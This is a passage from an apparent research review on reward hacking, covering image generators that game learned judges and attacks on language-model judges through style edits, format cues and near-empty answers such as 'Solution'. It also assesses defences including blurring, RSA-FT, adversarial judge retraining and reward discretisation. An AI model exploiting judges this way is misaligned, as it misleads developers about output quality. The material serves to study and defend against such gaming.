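These losses of 0.02 to 0.04 are smaller than any simple filter's loss under adaptive attack, the smallest of which was 0.078, for differentiable JPEG. Under uninformed attack, however, random noise alone lost only 0.014. The smoothing tests used only ten photographs for each attack, so the correlations are very rough. Sorting scores into ten grades also hides any increase too small to change the grade, and the grading methods gave no answer for 5% to 10% of photographs.

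The guarantee is weak. On average, it covered changes with an L2 size of about 0.19. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of that size spread evenly over a photograph of 512 by 384 pixels would alter each pixel by about a sixteenth of one brightness level. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2025) has since developed median smoothing further for image-quality scorers.

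The benefit of denoisers counts against the argument that lost detail protects a judge, because a denoiser replaces the masked detail with plausible detail and gives the scorer something like an ordinary photograph. *Keep It Real*, a study of adaptive attacks on compression, similarly found that compression models that rebuild a realistic image were substantially harder to attack. Replacing suspicious detail may therefore be a better defence than removing it, although scores based on rebuilt detail don't measure the quality of the generator's own detail.

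### How far the benchmark applies to preference judges

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025) later expanded the benchmark to 30 defences and nine scorers. According to the project's page, the larger version includes AI-generated images and a scorer based on CLIP, which bring it closer to testing the judges that developers use to train image generators.

Even so, quality scorers are a harsh test for blur because they are largely meant to detect softness, grain and compression damage, all of which blur hides. A preference scorer also measures content, such as whether the boats are in the harbour, so blurring would probably reduce its accuracy less on ordinary images. The preference scorer might also have fewer exploits that depend on apparent sharpness.

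Resizing only modestly impaired the scoring of unattacked photographs, with a correlation of 0.688. The correlation was still 0.598 under attacks that did not account for the filter. An adaptive attack, which did account for it, reduced the correlation to 0.241, the lowest figure in the table, and moved the score by 81% of its range. The filter preserved most of the information about quality but also let through changes that fooled the scorer. Resizing can even create an exploit through an image-scaling attack, in which someone arranges the pixels of a large image so that a different picture appears when software shrinks it.

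## What happens when image generators are trained against altered judges

Unlike an attacker who alters one photograph, a generator in training has to learn patterns that raise the score across many prompts. These patterns may differ in spatial scale from the changes that fool quality scorers, and blurring the judge's input can only discourage those that depend on fine detail.

### The scale of recent gaming

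A heavy blur would not remove most of the gaming that researchers described in 2025 and 2026. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, it produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. When they trained it on an object detector, or on a model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt, it produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With every judge, the images also contained deformed or duplicated things, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues blame judges that don't enforce "fine-grained" correctness, by which they mean the absence of small content errors rather than accuracy at high spatial frequencies. An extra arm can stretch across half a picture, so it would still be visible in a blurred copy.

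*DeRaDiff* (2026) describes gaming as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports recurring styles and colours when the judge predicts human preference, and missing or simplified backgrounds when the judge uses rules to check for objects. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) also mentions artefacts and oversaturated colours that appear as scores rise.

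An older example resembles the harbour with too many boats. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on an object detector's score for "strawberry", and the bowls of fruit it generated contained more and more strawberries.

Image generators also game judges through fine-scale details. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* reports high-frequency noise, and *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports grid-like patterns that faded in and out during training with Flow-GRPO, a method that compares the scores of several images for the same prompt. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns.

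The training method may affect how fine the tricks are. The high-frequency noise came from ReFL, which passes the scorer's gradient back to the generator. According to Hong and colleagues, the researchers who reported the noise suspected that this access to gradients makes gaming worse. But Flow-GRPO uses only scores and still produced grids. Clark and colleagues' method uses gradients, and when they trained on HPSv2, the pictures became more colourful and less photographic. At most, gradients seem to make fine tricks more likely.

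These descriptions record what people noticed, not measured spatial frequencies, and people notice a lurid sky more easily than a faint pattern. Some of the changes may not be gaming. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* attributes a steady drift in style under Flow-GRPO to noisy updates that alter the generator at random, and blurring the judge's input wouldn't prevent that drift.

### Common scorers already work from small images

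Many image scorers shrink their input, as PickScore does. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) notes that developers have mostly trained image scorers on small inputs, for example 224 by 224 pixels. HPSv2 starts from the same CLIP network as PickScore, according to Clark and colleagues, so it probably receives images of about the same size.

Properly shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 9 original pixels, because 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles. For a 512-pixel image, the limit is about 4.6 pixels. Noise finer than that can't raise the score directly unless careless shrinking turns it into a coarser pattern. If such noise appears in the generator's pictures, it is more likely to be neglected detail or a side effect of a coarser change that does raise the score.

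So generators already game these scorers through one low-pass filter. An added blur must remove frequencies below 112 cycles to have much effect, and people rely most on about 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. Even then, the blur would leave the saturated colours and most of the extra limbs.

*Reward-Instruct* also reports that, as sceptics of degradation predict, training directly on low-resolution scorers made it hard to preserve fine detail in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Adding guidance from the original generator, which could already produce high-resolution images, made the results much clearer.

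In *Pinterest Canvas* (2026), Pinterest gave its judges more detail rather than less. It uses them to find defects in product pictures whose backgrounds a generator has extended. To capture fine detail, it increased the input from 224 by 224 pixels to 416 by 608, about five times as many pixels. Giving the judges the original picture for comparison also helped them detect defects.

### Switching off most of the aesthetic scorer

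Clark and colleagues tried to stop a generator from collapsing onto one kind of picture by adding dropout to its judge, the LAION aesthetic predictor. The generator still collapsed, even at a dropout rate of 0.95, which randomly switches off about 95% of the judge's units.

The dropout test is weak evidence about blur, because dropout disrupts the judge's internal calculations, not the image. The aesthetic predictor is a small network that works from the output of a CLIP image encoder, and the encoder receives the intact image. The test also measured variety, and *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proves that unrestrained training can destroy variety with any scorer. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score doesn't reward the generator for making different pictures for different requests.

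Clark and colleagues had more success with a remedy that left the judge unchanged. They stored the effects of training as a separate set of adjustments to the generator, then multiplied those adjustments by a number below 1, which moved the generator part of the way back to its original state. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, scaling worked better than stopping early or penalising departures from the original generator. The check is limited because both scorers started from the same network and may have the same blind spots.

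### Training through a JPEG filter

Another experiment by Clark and colleagues put a degradation inside the training loop, although not in front of a quality judge. They rewarded a generator for images that JPEG compression barely changed:

r(x) = −‖x − JPEG(x)‖²

One experiment used a differentiable version of JPEG with the compression ratio fixed at four to one, and the generator learned to make pictures that compress well. When the sign of the reward was reversed, the generator filled foregrounds and backgrounds with high-frequency detail. Further training produced strong textures and images that lost their meaning, such as an octopus with more than eight arms.

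A generator can therefore learn what a filter removes and adjust its images to suit the reward, as one would expect if training acts as an adaptive attack. The same problem affects an alarm that compares an image's score with that of its compressed copy. If a developer rewarded the generator for a small gap, it could probably learn to keep the gap small while still exploiting the judge in other ways.

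### Scoring an image after its worst small change

The most developed experiment on altered judges is RSA-FT, the method that Kim and Sim built on their comparison between gaming and adversarial attacks. It changes each image before scoring, but doesn't blur it. One part of the method works as follows:

1. The generator makes an image x for a prompt.
2. The scorer's gradient shows which small change to the pixels would lower the score fastest.
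3. RSA-FT makes that change, with a fixed L2 size ρ, which gives x′ = x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖.
4. The scorer scores x′, and training adjusts the generator to raise r(x′) instead of r(x).

When ρ is small, the new score is approximately

r(x′) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

so an image loses more points the more steeply its score depends on its pixels. Suppose one harbour scores 30.5 thanks to a delicate pattern, with a gradient of length 100, and another scores 30 with a gradient of length 10. With ρ at 0.01, the value Kim and Sim chose, the first drops to 29.5 and the second only to 29.9. The second harbour is now ahead.

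Unlike a blur, this change can affect any frequency. It occurs wherever the score is easiest to change, so the generator can't safely neglect any fixed part of the image. It is also deterministic, unlike the AugCLIP average of Liu and colleagues.

However, a change of size 0.01 is tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over a 512 by 512 image would alter each value by about 0.003 of a brightness level. The method can penalise a score that depends on exact pixel values, but it would barely penalise a lurid sky that raises the score gradually. Averaging over noise has much the same weakness.

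The other part of RSA-FT alters the generator instead of the judge's input. It shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, makes the image again with the shifted weights, and computes the training update from that image. It then applies the update to the original weights. This favours generators whose scores don't drop sharply after a slight change to their weights.

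### How much of the gain came from the altered input

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tested it on the HPD prompts, which accompany that scorer. The largest improvement came with AlignProp, a training method that passes the scorer's gradient back through a random number of the generator's drawing steps. AlignProp alone reached a training score of 24.93 and scored 0.032 on ImageReward, which was not used in training. Adding both parts of RSA-FT raised these scores to 32.02 and 0.528.

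If RSA-FT had only removed undeserved points, the training score should have fallen. It rose because AlignProp alone had barely improved on the untrained generator's score of 23.57, while two other methods, ReFL and DRTune, reached about 35 without RSA-FT. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a poor training run. AlignProp did show one sign of gaming, since PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21 while the training score rose.

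Kim and Sim also tested the two parts separately. The table gives the ImageReward scores from that test.

| Training method | Neither part | Altered image only | Altered weights only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

DRaFT-LV is one of Clark and colleagues' methods. Altering the image helped in all four cases, but altering only the weights helped slightly more with AlignProp and ReFL, so a developer can evidently get much of the benefit without changing the judge's input. With DRTune, altering only the image raised ImageReward but lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83.

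The paper's main results list ImageReward scores for the combined method of 0.903 with ReFL and 1.452 with DRTune. The second is probably a misprint, because the text also gives 0.903 for DRTune. The gains were smaller on larger generators. With SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, the method raised ImageReward scores on the HPD prompts by 0.02 to 0.11.

All these figures come from automated scorers. ImageReward is a better check than PickScore because it builds on a different network, BLIP, but it can still miss serious problems. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), ImageReward wasn't the training reward, yet it rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 training steps. Over the same steps, measured diversity among images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores each image separately, so it can't detect that the images have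 become more alike.

Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 people, which they present as supporting evidence but acknowledge is too small for firm conclusions. They suggest averaging over random noise instead of using the worst-case change, but did not test this. The RSA-FT results are encouraging evidence that altering the image before scoring can help. They provide little evidence about removing detail, because the altered image keeps practically all of it.

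### A second camera angle

A student project at Stanford University shows how a different camera view can stop a system from gaming its judge. A vision-language model scored pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the gripper was to a red target. With one fixed camera, the arm learned to line the gripper up with the target in the camera's view, but the gripper was often well in front of or behind the target. It reached the target in only 7% of attempts.

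The students then used a side view in half of the simulations and a front view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and the bias along the line of sight disappeared. A gripper that appears to touch the target in the front view may look far from it in the side view, so the trick no longer reliably earned a reward.

This supports varying the judge's input, but not removing information from it. A second view adds information about depth, but random blurs of a picture add nothing to the sharp version. Blurring wouldn't have stopped the arm's trick either, because the two large objects would still have looked aligned. Adding a second view also has no obvious equivalent for a generator that makes a single flat picture, because the scene can't be viewed from another angle.

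### A judge that looks for flaws

Hong and colleagues took the opposite approach to degradation and added a judge for the flaws that the others overlooked. Their ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture scores 0.75. Hong and colleagues used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question, without retraining the model. The procedure started from a short question about unrealistic artefacts. In each round, it examined pictures the model had misjudged, proposed new wordings, and kept those that worked best on about 200 example images. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction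 to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward chose correctly 80% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 39% to 68% for eight other scorers. The 80% may be slightly too high, because the examples used to tune the question came from a similarly small, hand-picked collection.

Hong and colleagues trained the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS, with and without ArtifactReward, and had GPT-4o rate the pictures.

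| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above its original level but removed most of the gain in aesthetics. Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to less exaggerated colour. The pictures still matched the prompt slightly less well than they did originally.

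These ratings come from another automated judge, and with longer training the generator might learn to game ArtifactReward too. Still, the result fits the kinds of gaming Hong and colleagues found. Their generator's pictures had extra limbs because no judge penalised them, and a judge that receives less detail would be no more likely to penalise them.

### A judge that keeps learning

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-GRPO, which updates the judge, a preference scorer, during training, as a GAN updates its discriminator.

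They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and used a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. They treated it as a sign of gaming if the generated pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures. They then retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart, with the reference pictures as good examples and the generated ones as bad.

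Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore, 22.82 and 22.78, up from 21.70 before training. But when twelve experts compared their pictures for 100 prompts, making about 1,200 judgments, they preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO's pictures 70% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than another automated score, and it shows how poorly PickScore measures image quality.

Retraining did not cure all of PickScore's faults. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO's pictures won on aesthetics but tended to lose some image quality. Mao and colleagues therefore tried a different judge built on DINOv2, a network that learns general visual features from images without labels. They added a small classifier that learns to separate reference pictures from generated ones, and combined two scores:

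r(x) = 0.7 × score for the whole image + 0.3 × average score for random patches

The whole-image score covers content and layout, and the patch scores cover texture and detail. People preferred pictures from the generator trained with this judge to those from the original generator on aesthetics (a 72.4% win rate), quality and match with the prompt. Its pictures also won on quality 93.5% of the time against those from Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore.

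The random patches degrade the input, because part of the judge's score depends on a different sample each time. But over time they cover local detail across the whole image, and the whole-image score covers the composition, which random crops alone can hide.

Some of the improvement probably came from copying a better generator. Mao and colleagues checked this by training Stable Diffusion 3 directly on the reference pictures. People preferred the DINOv2 version to this directly trained model more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality, so copying doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. The method also requires pictures better than the generator's own, which the developer of a leading generator may not have.

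A text-recognition reward needs a different fix because it is a fixed rule that can't be trained. *GARDO* (2025) reports that training on such a reward improved lettering but worsened image quality. Mao and colleagues combined a text-recognition reward with a score for similarity to a reference picture. Lettering accuracy was 0.91, the same as with Flow-GRPO, and people preferred the aesthetics of the new pictures 85.3% of the time.

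### The missing test of blur

A brief search of the literature found no experiment that compared a generator trained on a judge's scores of blurred or shrunken images with one trained on the same judge's scores of unaltered images. The closest is *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), which leaves the judge's input sharp. Its image generator starts from random noise, and the method searches for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring picture. It changes only the noise's low frequencies, which have the most influence on the result.

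The paper argues that this rules out the high-frequency tricks found by methods that follow the scorer's gradient, which can damage texture. Unlike blurring the judge's input, it has the advantage of letting the judge still penalise bad ropes and ripples. But the comparison changes both the search method and the frequencies, so it can't show which change prevented the tricks. The generator's weights also stay fixed, which limits how far any trick can develop.

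A direct test would start several copies of one generator from the same state and train them with the same method, changing only the judge:

1. The scorer receives images at its usual size.
2. The scorer receives images blurred to the detail of a 64 by 64 or 32 by 32 picture.
3. A version of the scorer, retrained on blurred images and the original human votes, receives the same blurred images.
4. The scorer receives sharp images with small random shifts.

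The retrained scorer would show whether any failure comes from the blur or from giving a scorer unfamiliar images. The random shifts would show whether a change that keeps the detail works as well as blur. Running the test with both a gradient-based method and Flow-GRPO would show whether blur helps mainly against the fine-grained tricks that gradients seem to encourage.

People would have to compare pictures from several points in each run, not just the end. A blurred scorer may give a weaker signal, so the generator trained against it might show less gaming simply because it has changed less. A fairer comparison would use generators that have moved equally far from the original, measured for example by KL divergence. Each comparison would need about 800 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

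The voters should judge both full-size pictures and copies shrunk to 224 pixels. If the generator trained on blurred images wins with the small copies but loses at full size, the blur has improved the harbour's layout but made fine details, such as the ropes, worse.

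## Degrading text before a language model judges it

Many automated judges work with text, comparing chatbot answers, grading essays or checking solutions to mathematics problems. Text has no standard equivalent of blurring an image, so a developer who wants a language model to ignore surface detail has to choose another way to degrade the input.

| Change to the answer | What it removes | What it keeps | Nearest change to an image |
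|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Exact wording | The claims and their order, if the paraphrase is accurate | Rebuilding a picture with plausible detail |
| Summarising | Padding, repetition and most detail | The main claims | Shrinking |
| Stripping formatting | Headings, bold type and bullet points | Every word | Removing colour |
| Truncating | Everything after a cut-off | The exact opening | Cropping |
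| Random character changes | Exact spelling | Most words, still readable | Adding noise |

Stripping formatting seems safest because it keeps every word, but it can still remove meaning. In Python code, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so removing it can break a correct program. Truncating is riskier because an answer's conclusion often comes last.

### Why text has no equivalent of blur

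Blurring an image removes fine detail and keeps coarse content, without requiring any understanding of the picture. In photographs, the coarse content is usually more important. The layout of a harbour, for example, matters more than the weave of a rope. In text, the length of a passage doesn't show how much it matters. Two paragraphs can be padding, while one short word determines whether the answer is right. Deleting "not" from "do not take these tablets together" reverses the advice. Changing one plus sign to a minus in a 2,000-character program alters 0.05% of the text and can make every result wrong.

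Words can't be averaged the way pixels can, either. The average of a black pixel and a white one is grey, but no word lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe".

Paraphrasing and summarising therefore usually need a second language model to decide what matters. If that model could always recognise the decisive word, it would already be doing much of the judge's work. It can also be gamed, because a policy trained on r(T(x)) can learn to write answers whose summaries make them look better than they are.

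### A summary that hides the deciding error

Suppose a user asks for a program that lists customers whose invoices are more than 90 days overdue. One answer praises the question, spends two paragraphs on the importance of cash flow, and then gives code that selects customers with "days overdue < 90". The comparison is backwards, so the program lists the wrong customers.

A reasonable summary might read, "The answer gives a short program that selects customers by how long their invoices are overdue, and explains how to run it." This leaves out the error along with the flattery and padding, so the same summary would fit a correct answer.

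Suppose also that the judge gives 6 points for correct code, 2 for a clear explanation, and 1 undeserved point each for flattery and padding. The judge treats the code as correct unless something in the summary suggests a mistake.

| Answer | Score on the full text | Score on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 8 | 8 |
| Flattering, padded and correct | 10 | 8 |
| Flattering, padded and wrong | 4 | 8 |

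Summarising removes 2 undeserved points from each padded answer, but it gives the wrong answer 6 undeserved points for its code. The sign no longer affects the score, so training a policy on these scores does not reward it for getting the sign right.

Telling the summariser to copy all code would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with an answer whose fault was a missing warning. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on pairs in which one answer had a planted error, such as an invented fact or an omitted qualification. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the error was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall, at 80.5%, but did 11.3 percentage points better than Sonnet on omissions.

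These figures make the judges look worse than they usually are, because the hard items were ones that at least one judge had got wrong. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of test. Still, omissions seem hard to notice even when the judge sees the whole answer. Summarising makes them harder to notice because every summary leaves something out. The judge can't tell whether the writer or the summariser dropped a warning.

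### What language-model judges reward on the surface

The case for degrading text is that judges reward surface features such as length. Li, Liu and colleagues padded the worse answer in each pair to about twice its length, and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the better answer both with and without the padding. Some judges resisted padding far better than others, with the best and worst scoring 74 percentage points apart on the hard items.

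*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker could gain from style alone. The attack program made stylistic edits meant to preserve an answer's meaning, and learned from the judge's scores which edits worked. Within 25 tries per answer, it raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge. Some of that gain may be luck, because the program kept the highest score it found, but repeated general rewriting with the same number of tries gained less.

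All five judges favoured longer answers and more italics. Their other preferences differed, and edits tuned to one judge often failed on another. This supports checking a policy with a judge other than the one used to train it.

Yang and colleagues then tried style control, which estimates how much of a score comes from simple features such as length and headings and subtracts it. The inflated scores hardly changed, which is slightly surprising because every judge favoured length. Either length accounted for little of the increase, or the correction underestimated its effect.

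Automated judges can also reward an answer's format instead of its correctness. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a standard set of mathematics problems, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When the two formats were swapped, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from 95% to 73%. Giving every answer the same format would remove this cue without changing the reasoning. This is probably the best argument for any of the text filters in the first table. Another reward model lost no accuracy from the swap, so the benefit would depend on the judge.

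### Answers with no content

The crudest exploits are responses with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found them after a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing only stock openings such as "Solution", which the judge accepted.

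They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of reasoning problems. On average, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. This counts against the claim that coarse content is hard to fake, since these responses have no content.

Truncation was useful for training the judge. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written answers to their first sentence, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted empty responses only 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with people remained high. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which on their own lowered the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated answers helped mainly with the worst cases, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

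Truncating answers at scoring time would have had the opposite effect. If the judge received only the first sentence of each answer, an honest solution would look much like the exploit.

Hiding the question worked better. When Qwen2.5-72B received only the response and the reference answer, the share of empty responses it accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on more general reasoning problems. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding the question for mathematics but warn that other problems often can't be judged without it. Giving the judge less information made it harder to fool, although this method removes the question and leaves the policy's answer intact.

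Averaging was less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the larger Qwen model's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The reasoning may have caused the increase, but voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes in most of its attempts.

### What text filters cost on honest answers

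*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defences on machine translation, including re-tokenising. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and re-tokenising splits the text into different tokens than usual. A person can still read the text, but the change disrupts patterns that depend on particular tokens.

The table compares re-tokenising with three other defences. Two reject suspicious answers, one by using a second language model as a detector and the other by flagging passages to which a language model assigns low probability. The third puts markers around the answer to separate it from the judge's instructions. For the two detectors, "Honest judging kept" is the share of honest answers they accept. For re-tokenising and the markers, it is how well the defence preserves the judge's normal scores.

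| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest judging kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | – |
| Re-tokenising | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Flagging improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |

Re-tokenising stopped the most attacks but also did the most damage to the judge's scoring. The two results may be connected. An attack counts as successful when it raises the score by more than any change in quality would justify, and a judge whose scores no longer respond properly to the text will show fewer such increases. Blurred image-quality scorers had the same problem.

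The attackers also did not know about the defences, and Li, Xu and colleagues leave informed attacks to future work. Image filters did badly against informed attackers, so 16.8% is probably optimistic for a policy that trains through the filter.

Wu and colleagues provide a better measure of how much paraphrasing reduces reward models' accuracy. They altered ordinary pairs of answers and checked how often the models still preferred the better one. The table shows three of the ten models they tested, all from the Skywork family.

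| Change | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Reward model, 27 billion | Critic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 83% | 92% |
| Paraphrase | 75% | 68% | 82% |
| Five rounds of translation into Spanish and back | 75% | 70% | 79% |
| One character replaced in 30% of words | 85% | 64% | 89% |
| One word deleted | 89% | 79% | 90% |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' scores by 10 to 16 percentage points and hurt two of the three more than typing errors did. Deleting one word had little effect, but a word chosen at random is rarely one that decides the answer, such as "not". The table also leaves out mathematics and code, where changing a character could do the most harm.

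Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on surface cues that a developer would be glad to lose, and the paraphrasing model may sometimes have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues also altered the prompt, which a filter wouldn't do. Even so, a developer should expect paraphrasing to make a judge noticeably worse on honest answers.

Attackers can also use paraphrasing. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searches for rewordings of a scientific paper that raise an automated reviewer's score. It finds that paraphrasing submissions before review only partly counters the attack.

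### Training the judge on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues had more success when they used paraphrases to train the judge and let it score the original text. For a prompt x, an answer y with a human rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that answer, their training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first part keeps the score close to the human rating. The second penalises the judge for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, with a weight α that is usually 10.

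On difficult conversations, altering the text in various ways lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 16.6 points and that of the new one by only 8.7. The new model was less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered text (66.4% against 70.6%) but more accurate on altered text (57.7% against 54.1%). On safety questions, it was less accurate on both.

They also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. A separate language model preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. Picking the best of 64 puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, and the answers were compared by another automated judge. But this comparison measures the quality of the final answers, unlike the tests of text filters.

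### Discarding detail inside the judge

A reward model can also read the whole answer and discard detail internally. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck, which forces the network to describe each answer by a short, noisy list of numbers and compute the score from that list alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximises, which is the average over pairs of

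log P(winner preferred) − β(KL for the winner + KL for the loser)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the judge gives to the answer people preferred. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of an answer's noisy list is from a fixed distribution shared by all answers. Recording differences between answers therefore incurs a penalty. If every answer produced that fixed distribution, the penalty would be zero, but the judge couldn't tell good answers from bad.

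For example, suppose the fixed distribution is a standard bell curve and a number in the list follows a bell curve of the same width, centred on μ. Its KL penalty is μ²/2. Recording a feature as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other adds a penalty of 0.5 for each answer. The total is 1, which becomes 0.1 when multiplied by a β of 0.1. If the feature raises P from 70% to 80%, the gain is log(0.8/0.7), or about 0.13, which exceeds the penalty, so the feature is worth keeping. If P rises only to 75%, the gain is about 0.07, and training will tend to discard the feature.

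Unlike a summariser, the bottleneck learns from people's votes what to discard. It can keep the direction of a "less than" sign if errors of that kind decided enough of the votes in its training data. But if people tend to vote for longer answers, length helps to predict votes, so training favours keeping it. *InfoRM* also uses the compact lists to detect when a policy has started to over-optimise the score.

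### Making the score coarser

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the reward model's score coarser without changing the answer or the trained network. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, because Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win.

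Small differences matter because common training methods subtract the average score for the same prompt from each score and often divide by the standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but four score 2.00 and four score 2.02. The average is 2.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the scores become −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 10 would become the same values and have the same effect on the policy.

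Their remedy works in four steps:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times, with a random 2% of its units switched off each time. This is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores gives a standard deviation σ.
2. For each pair of answers, with scores μ₁ and μ₂, the method estimates the probability that the true scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance Δ.
3. It groups answers so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
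4. It replaces the scores with whole numbers that give the rank of each group.

Dropout in an image scorer did not stop a generator from collapsing, but here it only measures how stable a score is. If the errors follow bell curves and s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the probability is

Φ((Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂))/s) − Φ((−Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂))/s)

For the Skywork models, the tolerance Δ is 10 and the probability threshold is 0.8. If both standard deviations are 3, two scores that differ by 4 have a probability of 0.92 and can share a group, while two that differ by 8 have a probability of 0.68 and can't. The tolerance seems to account for much of the method's effect, since even if the scores were perfectly stable, the method would treat any two that differed by less than 10 as equal. Taking more dropout samples didn't improve the results either.

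Grouping made Skywork V1 worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On questions with several right answers, it treated equally good answers as equal 52.5% of the time after grouping, up from 42.4%, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 97.4% of the time, down from 99.2%. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% on a stricter measure, which requires every right answer to rank above every wrong one.

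### Training on grouped scores

To test the effect on gaming, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the better answer followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct or incorrect, and the "better" one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged much less and kept its accuracy.

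They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using rewards from four existing reward models, with a weak or strong penalty for departing from the original model. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on MATH, a set of competition problems. The original model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
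| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

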